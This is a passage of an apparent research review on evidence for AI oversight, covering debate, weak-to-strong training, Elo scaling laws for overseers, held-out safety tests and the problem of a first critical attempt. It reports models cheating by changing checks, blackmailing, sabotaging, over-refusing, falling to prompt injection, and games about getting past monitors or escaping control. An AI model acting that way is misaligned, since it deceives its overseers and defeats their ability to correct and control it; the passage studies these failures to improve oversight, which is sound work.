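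In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

This is partly good news for stronger systems, because a critic's lead over a fixed judge should grow as the critic improves. But a better critic doesn't make the judge more careful. Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring both conditions before relying on debate, though measuring the critic's lead requires known answers, which critical tasks usually lack. They treat their explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

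### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Experiments with people are slow, and nobody can make the human supervisor more or less capable at will. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the person with a small model. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels.
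3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

The large model might just learn to copy the small one's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better, because a large model may already be able to do the task from its earlier training, and the labels would only have to indicate which task to do. When the large model outperforms the small one supervising it, they call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

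They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

The ceiling is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. If the weak supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50%, of the gap between them, and a student that scores 60 has recovered none of it.

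Burns and colleagues used OpenAI models that spanned a ten-million-fold range of training compute. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task. On 22 language benchmarks, the share of the performance gap that students recovered rose as they grew, and the largest often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, the share fell as students grew. On reward modeling for ChatGPT, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. That task is the closest of the three to real safety training, so Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

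Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tasks with a small change to training that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when the supervisor disagreed. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. No method they tried worked in every setting.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it picked up the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained a model on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. When they added a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed near it. They consider the stability more important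 than the higher peak, because developers without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop.

### What later results add

By 2026, the shares recovered were much higher. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the weak supervisor's internal activity whether each label was right, then kept only the labels it predicted were right. In five of eight settings with general-knowledge questions, students trained this way were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on correct answers, and in one setting they were better.

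The network must be trained on correct answers from another task. It worked on new question sets in the same format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The method therefore suits tasks that closely resemble a well-understood task, but many critical tasks do not.

These results also show how much the share recovered depends on the starting point. In one setting, the weak supervisor scored 43.1%. A student with 13 times as many parameters scored as follows:

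| Training of the student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.8% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Trusted weak labels | 80.9% |
| Correct answers | 81.2% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure from the untrained student's score, so the random labels recovered 12% of the gap and the trusted ones 96%. If they had measured from the weak supervisor's score, as Burns and colleagues did, the random labels would have recovered 83%, but the untrained student would already have been at 81%. Kenton and colleagues' headline result, that debate recovered 45% of the gap, uses a third starting point, the accuracy of training without a critic. That 45% is 2.1 percentage points out of 4.7. Readers should look for the raw scores before comparing these percentages.

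The best evidence on whether these gains carry over to large systems comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on two small open models and recovered 23% of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents' best method recovered 97%. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the same method recovered 94% on maths and 47% on code, while the second-best method worsened results on code.

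Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure. The method had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4's score by only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues tested only one method, and they suspect that their way of drawing out what the model knew was too simple. But they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with. A large gain on one pair of small models is therefore weak evidence about other models, even when the task looks similar.

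### Elo ratings for the overseer and the overseen

None of these experiments directly measures the probability that oversight succeeds at a given capability gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate it in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and scored both sides with Elo, the rating system used in chess.

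If the overseer's rating is *E₁* and the overseen system's rating is *E₂*, then

*P*(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E₂* − *E₁*)/400)).

If the two ratings are equal, the overseer wins 50% of the time. If the overseen system is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is 1 and the overseer wins 1 / (1 + 10) of the time, or about 9%. If the gap is 800 points, the overseer wins about 1% of the time.

Each model has two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as the overseen system. Engels and colleagues wanted to predict both from the model's general ability, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected each game rating to stay flat while a model is too weak to play at all, rise in a straight line as its general ability increases, and flatten again once it plays as well as anyone can. Ratings in a simple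 counting game with a known winning strategy roughly followed this curve, though weaker models strayed from it.

Engels and colleagues then used four games that resemble oversight more closely. They estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability:

| Game | As models get stronger | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Party game with a hidden traitor | Both sides improve, the overseer faster | 13.5% |
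| Debate before a judge | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Code review for a planted fault | The author improves much faster than the reviewer | 10.0% |
| Role-play of keeping an AI under control | The overseer improves, the overseen AI hardly does | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but its 51.7% may represent less skill than the 13.5% in the party game. A judge who picks a side at random wins half the time in debate, while a random player almost never wins the other games.

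Two of the other figures are close to the 9% from the plain formula, but this doesn't confirm the formula. The 400 points in the table are a difference in general ability, which translates into game skill at a different rate in each game. The estimates also allow for intermediate overseers where they would help.

The slopes need interpretation too. In the code game, stronger authors won more often because they were better at producing a fault that worked. Reviewers caught their working faults about as often as those of weaker authors. In the role-play, stronger AIs did not win more often, possibly because all the models tried similar strategies. Engels and colleagues also told the models to misbehave, and a system with its own reasons to do so might act differently.

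### Chains of overseers

Developers could try to cross the 400-point gap in smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the steps' success rates to get the overall rate.

Whether a chain helps depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. The following table applies the Elo formula to invented games in which both sides gain one point of game skill per point of general ability. The total gap in general ability is always 400 points.

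| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 200 points | 24.0% | 25.0% | 16.8% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |

With no advantage, the overseer is more likely to lose than win at every step, so extra steps only add chances to fail. With an advantage of 400 points, two steps are better than one, but four are worse than two. Over larger gaps, Engels and colleagues found that a chain of steps could sometimes raise the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%, if the overseer's advantage in the game was large enough. In their four games, success generally fell as the target system got stronger, even with the best number of steps.

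Multiplying the rates assumes that the steps are independent. But a system that got past its overseer would oversee the next system, and might let it through on purpose. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound.

Burns and colleagues tried a chain in 2023, with two models of intermediate size between the weak supervisor and the strongest student. It clearly helped on chess, where large gaps were the problem, but only slightly on the language tasks and not at all with reward models. Chains are therefore most promising where a technique works well across a small gap and badly across a large one, and researchers can check for this pattern before building a chain.

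### How to read a trend line

Readers will usually want to extend a trend line for oversight to systems that don't exist yet. How far this is reasonable depends first on how many models the line is based on. Engels and colleagues ran thousands of games, but they had only 14 models, and only 13 for two of the types of game. Running more games makes the point for each model more precise but doesn't add points. A curve with two flat ends has four adjustable numbers, so 14 points give little information about where it bends.

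The study's models had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points. No overseer faced a system 400 points above it, so the success rates at that gap are extrapolations. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, which is much weaker than the systems developers now need to oversee.

The hard end of the range matters most for critical tasks, but it usually has the least data. For their estimates in the four games, Engels and colleagues assumed that neither side's skill levels off. If the overseer's skill did level off just above the sampled range, a stronger overseer would be no better than a weaker one and a chain would be useless, but the 14 points would be the same.

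Researchers can test an extrapolation by holding out the hardest cases until they have fitted the curve. Gao and colleagues tested their formula for reward models this way. Burns and colleagues set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks while they developed their methods. Engels and colleagues could have fitted their curves to the ten weakest models and predicted the other four. That test would have been modest, but more informative than a good fit to all 14.

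Success percentages can also hide an approaching failure. Suppose an overseer starts 800 Elo points ahead and each new generation of the overseen system gains 200 points:

| Overseer's lead | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 800 | 99.0% |
| 600 | 96.9% |
| 400 | 90.9% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 0 | 50.0% |
| −200 | 24.0% |

The success rate falls to 24% by the last row, whereas extrapolating from the two-point loss after the first two generations would suggest about 88%. The rating difference falls steadily throughout, so a paper should plot it, or the logarithm of the odds of success, alongside the percentage.

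Trends can also differ between tasks. With the same technique and model family, the share recovered rose with student size on language tasks and fell on chess. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements both when supervisor and student are closer in size and when the student is bigger, so the result depends on which of the two a researcher varies. Papers that claim oversight "improves with scale" should state whether the overseer, the overseen system or both grew.

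Researchers can use a line that meets these conditions to compare techniques, for example to find whether one declines more slowly than another over the tested range. The line can also give early warning, because a technique that is already declining on easy tasks will probably not recover on hard ones. It can't give a failure rate for a much stronger system on a different task.

### Tasks with known answers

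All of this evidence comes from tasks with known answers, which may differ from the tasks that matter. A person or program had to be able to establish each answer, so the experiments' design excludes errors that nobody can recognise. Bowman and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model had in effect practised the task, whereas oversight will matter most on work unlike anything in training.

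Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results may be too optimistic. Their large models had learned from text written by people, so they had already seen human-level performance on these tasks, and that performance may have been unusually easy to draw out. Future models may also be better at imitating human mistakes than today's large models are at imitating the mistakes of small ones.

The main reply is that the supervisor in a good experiment doesn't have the answers. Kenton and colleagues kept the correct maths answers out of debate training and used them only to measure the results. The judge therefore worked much as it would on a task without an answer key, while the researchers could see when the model began to fool it. They needed the known answers to discover that ordinary training with an AI judge was making the model worse.

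This reply is more convincing about failures than about successes. A supervisor that misses errors an expert can see will hardly do better with errors no expert can see. But a supervisor that catches the visible errors may still miss the hidden ones, which may be of a different kind. Elasky and colleagues describe the extension of their result to work without checkable answers as a hypothesis. Researchers can narrow the gap between checkable and uncheckable work, though not close it, by choosing tasks whose answers take a lot of work to obtain, such as a proof that takes a specialist a week to check.

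Experience with real systems would help settle the matter, but there is little of it. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The closest examples are Kenton and colleagues' debate training, which was a research experiment at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's trial on its production infrastructure, which produced no clear improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic do use models to review the actions of coding agents, but those reviewers mostly save time on decisions that people could make themselves. Laboratories may also use unpublished methods.

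RLHF has years of use to compare with its early experiments. Debate and weak-to-strong training have no such record, so a developer who relied on either for a critical task today would be extrapolating from maths problems, quiz questions and games.

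## Test safe behaviour on tasks left out of training

Results on maths problems and games don't show whether an agent that behaves safely on one kind of task will also do so on another. Researchers can test this by training the agent to behave safely on some tasks, leaving others out, and then running it on both groups.

The test is most useful when researchers measure skill as well as safety. In an invented example, an agent completes 95% of the tasks it trained on and follows the safety rules in 96% of them. On held-out tasks, it completes 90% and follows the rules in 70%. If its completion rate had fallen as far as its rule-following, people would probably notice the unfinished work. Because it still completes most tasks, its users have little reason to check how it does them.

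A lack of skill can look like safety, since an agent that can't find a customer database can't leak it. Researchers can tell the two apart by counting safe completions, which are runs where the agent finishes the task without breaking a rule.

### Why safety may carry over less well than skill

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap is only partly due to current training methods, because the safe way to do a task can depend on the task in a more complicated way than the ordinary way does.

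For example, suppose a drone has to fly to a target on the other side of a no-fly zone. If the target moves a metre to the left, the direct route hardly changes, but the best route around the zone may switch from the right side to the left. A pilot who had practised only with the old target would know roughly how to reach the new one, but not how to reach it safely.

A Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive the correct behaviour is to changes in the task. The difference between the correct behaviours for any two tasks is at most the constant times the difference between the tasks, and the constant is the smallest number for which this holds. If an agent has learned one task perfectly and copies that behaviour on a new task 0.1 units away, its error is at most 0.2 when the constant is 2, but could be as large as 10 when the constant is 100.

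Slutzky and colleagues prove a theorem about a standard problem in control theory, in which a controller keeps a system near a resting point. The system's state *x* changes at each step according to

next *x* = *Ax* + *Bu* + *Dw*,

where *u* is the controller's action, *w* is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and *A*, *B* and *D* are fixed matrices. The task is a matrix *Q*, which sets the cost of each kind of departure from the resting point. Another fixed matrix, *R*, sets the cost of acting. The best ordinary controller for a task gets the best average result. The best safe controller gets the best result against the worst possible disturbances of a limited total size. Both controllers change when *Q* changes, and their Lipschitz constants *L* satisfy

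*L*(safe) ≥ *α*³ / (‖*A*‖ (2 + 4‖*B*‖²‖*R*⁻¹‖)) × *L*(ordinary).

Here ‖*A*‖ is the largest factor by which *A* can stretch a vector. The number *α* lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when *A*, *B* and *R* have their most extreme effects in the same direction.

The theorem has three conditions. The system must settle quickly without help, which means ‖*A*‖ must be well below 1. The four fixed matrices must be symmetric and commute, so that the system splits into separate one-dimensional systems. Disturbances must affect at least one of the directions that determine *α*.

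The theorem shows that safety is harder only for some parameter values. If *α*, ‖*B*‖ and ‖*R*⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the factor in front of *L*(ordinary) is 1/(6‖*A*‖), and the conditions allow ‖*A*‖ up to about 0.26. At ‖*A*‖ = 0.05, the safe controller's constant is at least 3.3 times the ordinary one's. At ‖*A*‖ = 0.25, the factor is 0.67, so the theorem allows the safe controller to be less sensitive than the ordinary one.

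The factor can be arbitrarily large when ‖*A*‖ is close to zero. Such a system needs almost no control, and Slutzky and colleagues show that the ordinary controller then hardly varies from task to task. A very large factor may therefore reflect how easy ordinary control has become as much as how hard safe control is. Their simulations are more persuasive, because the safe controller's estimated constant was consistently larger than the ordinary controller's in randomly generated systems, even when the theorem's conditions didn't hold.

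### A drone and a customer database

Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to copy a teacher. In each setting, one teacher did the tasks safely and another ignored safety. The researchers measured imitation error, the distance between the agent's output and its teacher's on the same input.

One agent was a small neural network that flew a simulated quadcopter to a target position. Its safe teacher either avoided a set of forbidden cubes or coped with the worst possible pushes from a force of limited strength. The other agent was LLaMA-3.2, a language model with one billion parameters, which handled records in a simulated customer database. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety requirements in its instructions. The requirements included telling the user before saving personal information and warning about an invalid email address.

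| Setting | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Copes with pushes | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer database | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer database | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |

On the trained database tasks, the two agents copied their teachers about equally well. On new tasks, the error rose by 7% for the agent copying the ordinary teacher and by 57% for the agent copying the safe one. A developer who tested only on the trained tasks would have missed this difference.

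This design measures skill and safety on the same scale, which is hard to do with completion rates and rule violations. But imitation error doesn't show how often the agents did something dangerous. An agent could word a warning differently from its teacher and do no harm, or copy nearly everything and leave out the one warning that mattered. The results show only that safe behaviour was harder to copy on new tasks.

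The paper's own findings may not hold at larger scale. Its agents were small and learned only by imitation, and Slutzky and colleagues say they did not test other methods, such as learning from direct interaction with an environment. A much larger model might already have learned why personal information needs care, and so depend less on the training tasks, but it might also face much more varied dangers. The experiments are good evidence that safety and skill can transfer at different rates, but they don't provide an estimate of the gap for a frontier model.

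### Safety learned by trial and error

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks that an agent can complete within the rules but that earn it more reward if it breaks one. One version of the model received only the task reward. Another lost one point of reward whenever it broke a rule at any stage of the task.

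In one test, Shen trained both versions, one with reward only and one with the penalty, on software repair alone, where a model can cheat by changing the checks or submitting an out-of-date report. Shen then tested them on allocating a budget over several periods, where a model can cheat by overspending. The work and the rule were both new, though the tasks were built by the same method. Violations that earned more than any honest strategy occurred in 45.2% of runs with reward-only training and 27.4% with the penalty.

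The comparison looks less impressive once the untrained model is included:

| Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Untrained | Reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Budget allocation | Profitable violations | 32.3% | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| Software repair | Budget allocation | All violations | 62.9% | 74.2% | 62.9% |
| Budgets and paid requests | Releases with changing rules | Safe completions | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
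| Budgets and paid requests | Releases with changing rules and permissions | Safe completions | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |

In 62 runs on budget allocation, the penalty-trained model committed only three fewer profitable violations than the untrained model, and the same number of violations overall. Most of the apparent improvement came from avoiding the harm that reward-only training did. On the repair tasks, the penalty cut violations from 48 in 48 runs to none, so much of its effect did not carry over to budget allocation.

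The release tasks are stronger evidence of transfer. The agent had trained on spending limits, but these tasks required it to notice that a report or an approval had gone out of date after the owner changed the rules. It did so much more often than the untrained model. All three versions finished all the work in every run, so they would have scored the same on a test of skill alone.

Shen also tested the changing-rules task in four settings, which had different descriptions and tool names but the same calculations and rules. The penalty-trained model completed 88% of runs safely in a warehouse setting but only 46% in public services. The untrained model also did worst in public services, so that setting may have been harder. A researcher who tested only one setting could still have reported a very different result. All these figures come from one small model, and Shen says the effect of model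 size remains untested.

### Transfer that faded with distance

Results can also depend on how far the test is from the training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) found that adding positive writing about AI to a model's early training improved its later alignment scores. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a version of this idea on a model similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents, mostly stories, articles and papers, in which an AI had a chance to misbehave and didn't. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AI did misbehave, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and coding, with no safety training.

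The test closest to the training used multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents. The copy trained on documents about good behaviour did best and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour did worst, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On five of seven chat tests, these two copies scored about the same. On tests of agents, which included impossible coding problems that tempt a model to cheat, the average scores of all three copies did not differ significantly.

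The copy trained on stories about bad AI behaviour was a very useful control. Without it, the researchers might have concluded that the good behaviour in the other copy's stories had transferred to chat. But on the chat tests, both copies did at least as well as the one trained on no stories about AI behaviour, and they did about as well as each other. The subject of the stories therefore probably mattered more than whether the behaviour in them was good or bad.

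OpenAI calls these results preliminary and tested only one kind of document. The results also don't show that the effects of training always fade this way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas used in training. A plausible explanation for the difference is that models learn less from reading about an AI's choices than from practising them, but the studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

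### Training close to the test and far from it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared training on tasks that closely resembled a test with training on tasks that resembled it less. The test put Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model did one of these in 22% of runs on average.

The Anthropic researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

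The more distant training data consisted of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asked Claude for advice. Claude only had to give good advice, and had no tools and faced no temptation itself. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the near-copies. This transfer is impressive because safety training in chat has often failed to carry over from advising someone to acting alone.

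The advice had to be good, though. Claude normally revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without this revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

Kutasov and colleagues also used a broader automated assessment to check whether either kind of training improved behaviour elsewhere. Training on the near-copies did not improve it, even though it lowered the score on the original test. They consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in the broader assessment.

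These results agree with those of Slutzky and colleagues more than they first appear to, because copying safe actions transferred poorly in both studies. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for task representations that simplify the link between a task and its safe execution. Explaining why blackmail is wrong may have a similar effect, because the same reason applies in many situations that call for quite different actions. Neither study tested this possibility directly.

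Even the successful method was tested on a limited range of dangers. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 0% misbehaviour rate on the blackmail and sabotage tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say that this doesn't rule out misbehaviour in other situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described four more kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

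### From small models to larger ones

A held-out task tests whether behaviour carries over between tasks in the same model. Researchers also need to know whether a training method that works on a small model will work on a larger one. They usually test this by repeating the training on the larger model.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduced each of ten failures, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in models of two to seven billion parameters. They then applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods still improved results on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures, and the larger models also generally did better in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

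This is good evidence for a modest increase in model size. The largest of these models had at most about 33 billion parameters. Results can change with a bigger increase. For example, one of Wen and colleagues' methods for weak-to-strong training worked well on small models but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. But Sonnet 5 searched for the method on the large model, so the result doesn't show whether methods found on small models work on larger ones. The result also covers only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying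 to reduce.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, moved lessons in both directions. They first took the main lesson of *Teaching Claude Why* down to a four-billion-parameter model and a harmless habit, putting the final answer in a box. The model trained on maths answers and then answered questions on other subjects. With examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of the new answers. When each example began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate was 94.5%.

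This result seems to support the lesson only in part. When the researchers replaced the reason with a sentence saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems, the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers, and they have no explanation for this. A clear statement of the rule helped more than any other sentence, but more than half of the improvement appeared without it. Using a toy model was valuable here because running such a control on it takes little compute.

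De la Fuente and Conmy then checked whether another finding from their small models held in a model with 32 billion parameters. Training a model on text written by another model can damage its abilities, and they saw this damage in both the small models and the larger one. The larger model had been trained on answers written by Claude as part of *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). Mixing in ordinary answers that the larger model had written itself restored most of its score on difficult science questions and kept its rate of misbehaviour low.

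When De la Fuente and Conmy continued training the larger model on harmless material unrelated to safety, it lost some of its improvement in safety, which a test straight after safety training would have missed. At the worst point, a version whose safety training consisted only of example answers had lost 88% of that improvement, while its science score recovered. A version first trained on documents about the intended values lost 39%. Each figure comes from one run, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Developers often continue training a model after teaching it to behave safely, so they should repeat the safety test after the last stage.

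Other studies leave the effect of model size unclear. OpenAI's documents had a weaker effect than Tice and colleagues had reported, but OpenAI changed both the model and the later training, so either could be the cause. Kutasov and colleagues did most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium models. They have used the methods on every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. The favourable results so far support trying a fix that worked on a small model on a larger one, but not relying on it there without testing it again.

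### Which tasks to hold out

Researchers should hold out whole kinds of task. If an agent was trained on budgets, giving it a new budget with different numbers mainly tests whether it memorised the old ones. Results from a single benchmark can also be misleading. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI agents worked on one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model wrongly obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others for the same failure. The negative figure means the model got worse.

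In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues chose held-out benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the training tasks in a different setting. For example, they treat lying under pressure and following an instruction to lie as different mechanisms, because a method that fixes one may not fix the other. This choice makes sense for studying why a method works, but it is too lenient for judging whether the method will hold on a critical task, where a lie does the same damage whatever caused it. A paper can include both kinds of test if it labels each one.

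The number of kinds of held-out task matters more than the number of runs. Shen's 62 runs on budget allocation give a fairly precise rate for that task, but they are only one example of transfer to a new kind of task. If an agent passes on all of ten held-out kinds, chosen at random from the kinds it will meet, it could still fail on up to 26% of those kinds, at a 95% confidence level. Researchers would need 59 kinds without a failure to bring that limit below 5%. Real samples are also rarely random, because people tend to choose tasks that are easy to build.

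### How far away, and compared with what

The held-out tasks should differ from the training tasks at least as much as the intended use does. If developers trained an agent in chat and will let it run software, the test must include running software. For many critical tasks, nobody can build a test that different from training, so it helps to test at several degrees of difference and look for a trend. A researcher might start with new examples of a trained task, then change the wording and tools, then the kind of work, and finally the format. If safety falls much faster than skill as the tasks become less like training, the agent will probably be competent but unsafe on tasks that differ even more. If safety stays steady, that is encouraging, although a model that recognises the tests may behave better in them than in real use.

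The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Three comparisons answer different questions:

| Compare the safety-trained model with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| The model before this training | Whether training made the model safer than it was |
| A model trained only for skill | Whether safety training prevented harm that skill training does |
| A model given similar training without the safety lesson | Whether the lesson itself made the difference |

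Shen's 45.2% and 27.4% come from the comparison with a skill-trained model. That comparison is right for a developer who will train for skill anyway, but a reader could easily mistake the figures for improvements on the original model. OpenAI's documents about bad behaviour and the irrelevant sentence in the boxing experiment served as the third comparison, and both changed how the main result should be read.

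Researchers also need a baseline for general ability and a test precise enough to detect a loss. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but their test could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The methods they selected lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and still passed. They say the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't prove that ability was unchanged. A model can also appear safer because it refuses more requests. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, some methods that scored very well made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless questions, and the researchers had to exclude them.

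Held-out tasks no longer provide an independent test once researchers use them to choose between methods. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked whichever of the leading methods did best on the held-out benchmark. They therefore relied on a further test, the simulated conversations, which had played no part in the choice. Researchers who have only one set of held-out tasks should not test on it until they have chosen a method.

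## Judge the tasks on which a first failure is unacceptable

Holding out tasks for testing doesn't help when attempting them is dangerous. For example, developers can't use real blackouts to test an agent that runs a power grid. In such cases, they have to infer how an agent will behave from other tests, or arrange the work so that a failure does less harm.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails each trial with the same small probability *p*, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the next. The probability of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

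(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (about 2.996), rounded up. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. An agent with that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million actions.

Engineers often count reliability in nines. Success 99% of the time is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine takes ten times as many failure-free trials to establish.

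| Reliability | Clean trials needed | Expected failures in a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two nines (99%) | 300 | 10,000 |
| Three nines (99.9%) | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Four nines (99.99%) | 30,000 | 100 |
| Six nines (99.9999%) | 3 million | 1 |

An agent that succeeds on 99.9999% of its actions is still too unreliable if it will take a million actions and one failure is unacceptable, since it would complete them all without a failure only 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that a deployment has at least a 95% chance of no failure, developers need about 58 times as many trials without a failure as the deployment has actions, or about 58 million trials for a million actions. They can run that many in a simulator only if a program, rather than a person, can check each result.

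These figures also hold only if the trials are independent, which they rarely are in real tests. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, they provide only as much evidence as 30 trials. The agent could still fail in up to 9.5% of scenarios.

The count restarts when developers change the system. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with some early exercises that reward a model for respecting boundaries and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

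Failures in use can also cluster. Copies of a model share the same weights, so an unusual input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean months without trouble and then a thousand failures in one afternoon, which would be much worse for a power grid than the same number spread over a year.

### The first critical attempt

In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a problem that more trials would not solve. When safety depends on an AI system's motives, the system has some option, such as escaping human control, that people are counting on it to refuse. Developers can't safely test this directly, because they would have to offer the system the real option. They can safely offer a fake or harmless option, but that only tests how the system behaves when the option is fake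 or harmless. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes", because people may be unable to correct the system after a failure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into the periods before and after a system becomes able to take over. Researchers have to develop safety methods in the first period that will work in the second. They compare this to building space probes, which engineers can test only on Earth and can't bring back for repair. They expect any method available today to fail because of the differences between the two periods.

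Carlsmith is less pessimistic. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had one, and he notes that the first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded. A system also only needs to behave safely when faced with the dangerous options it will actually have, not every imaginable one.

Both of his examples had advantages that AI developers may lack. A friend's mind works much like one's own. The Moon landing had a nearly complete rehearsal two months earlier, when Apollo 10 flew the mission without the final descent. Carlsmith himself lists five difficulties that are worse with AI:

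- people may misjudge the system's behaviour even in safe tests
- they may recognise bad behaviour without being able to train it away
- they can't yet create some of the situations that matter, such as one in which the system is far more intelligent
- the system may deliberately undermine the tests
- nobody understands its internal workings well

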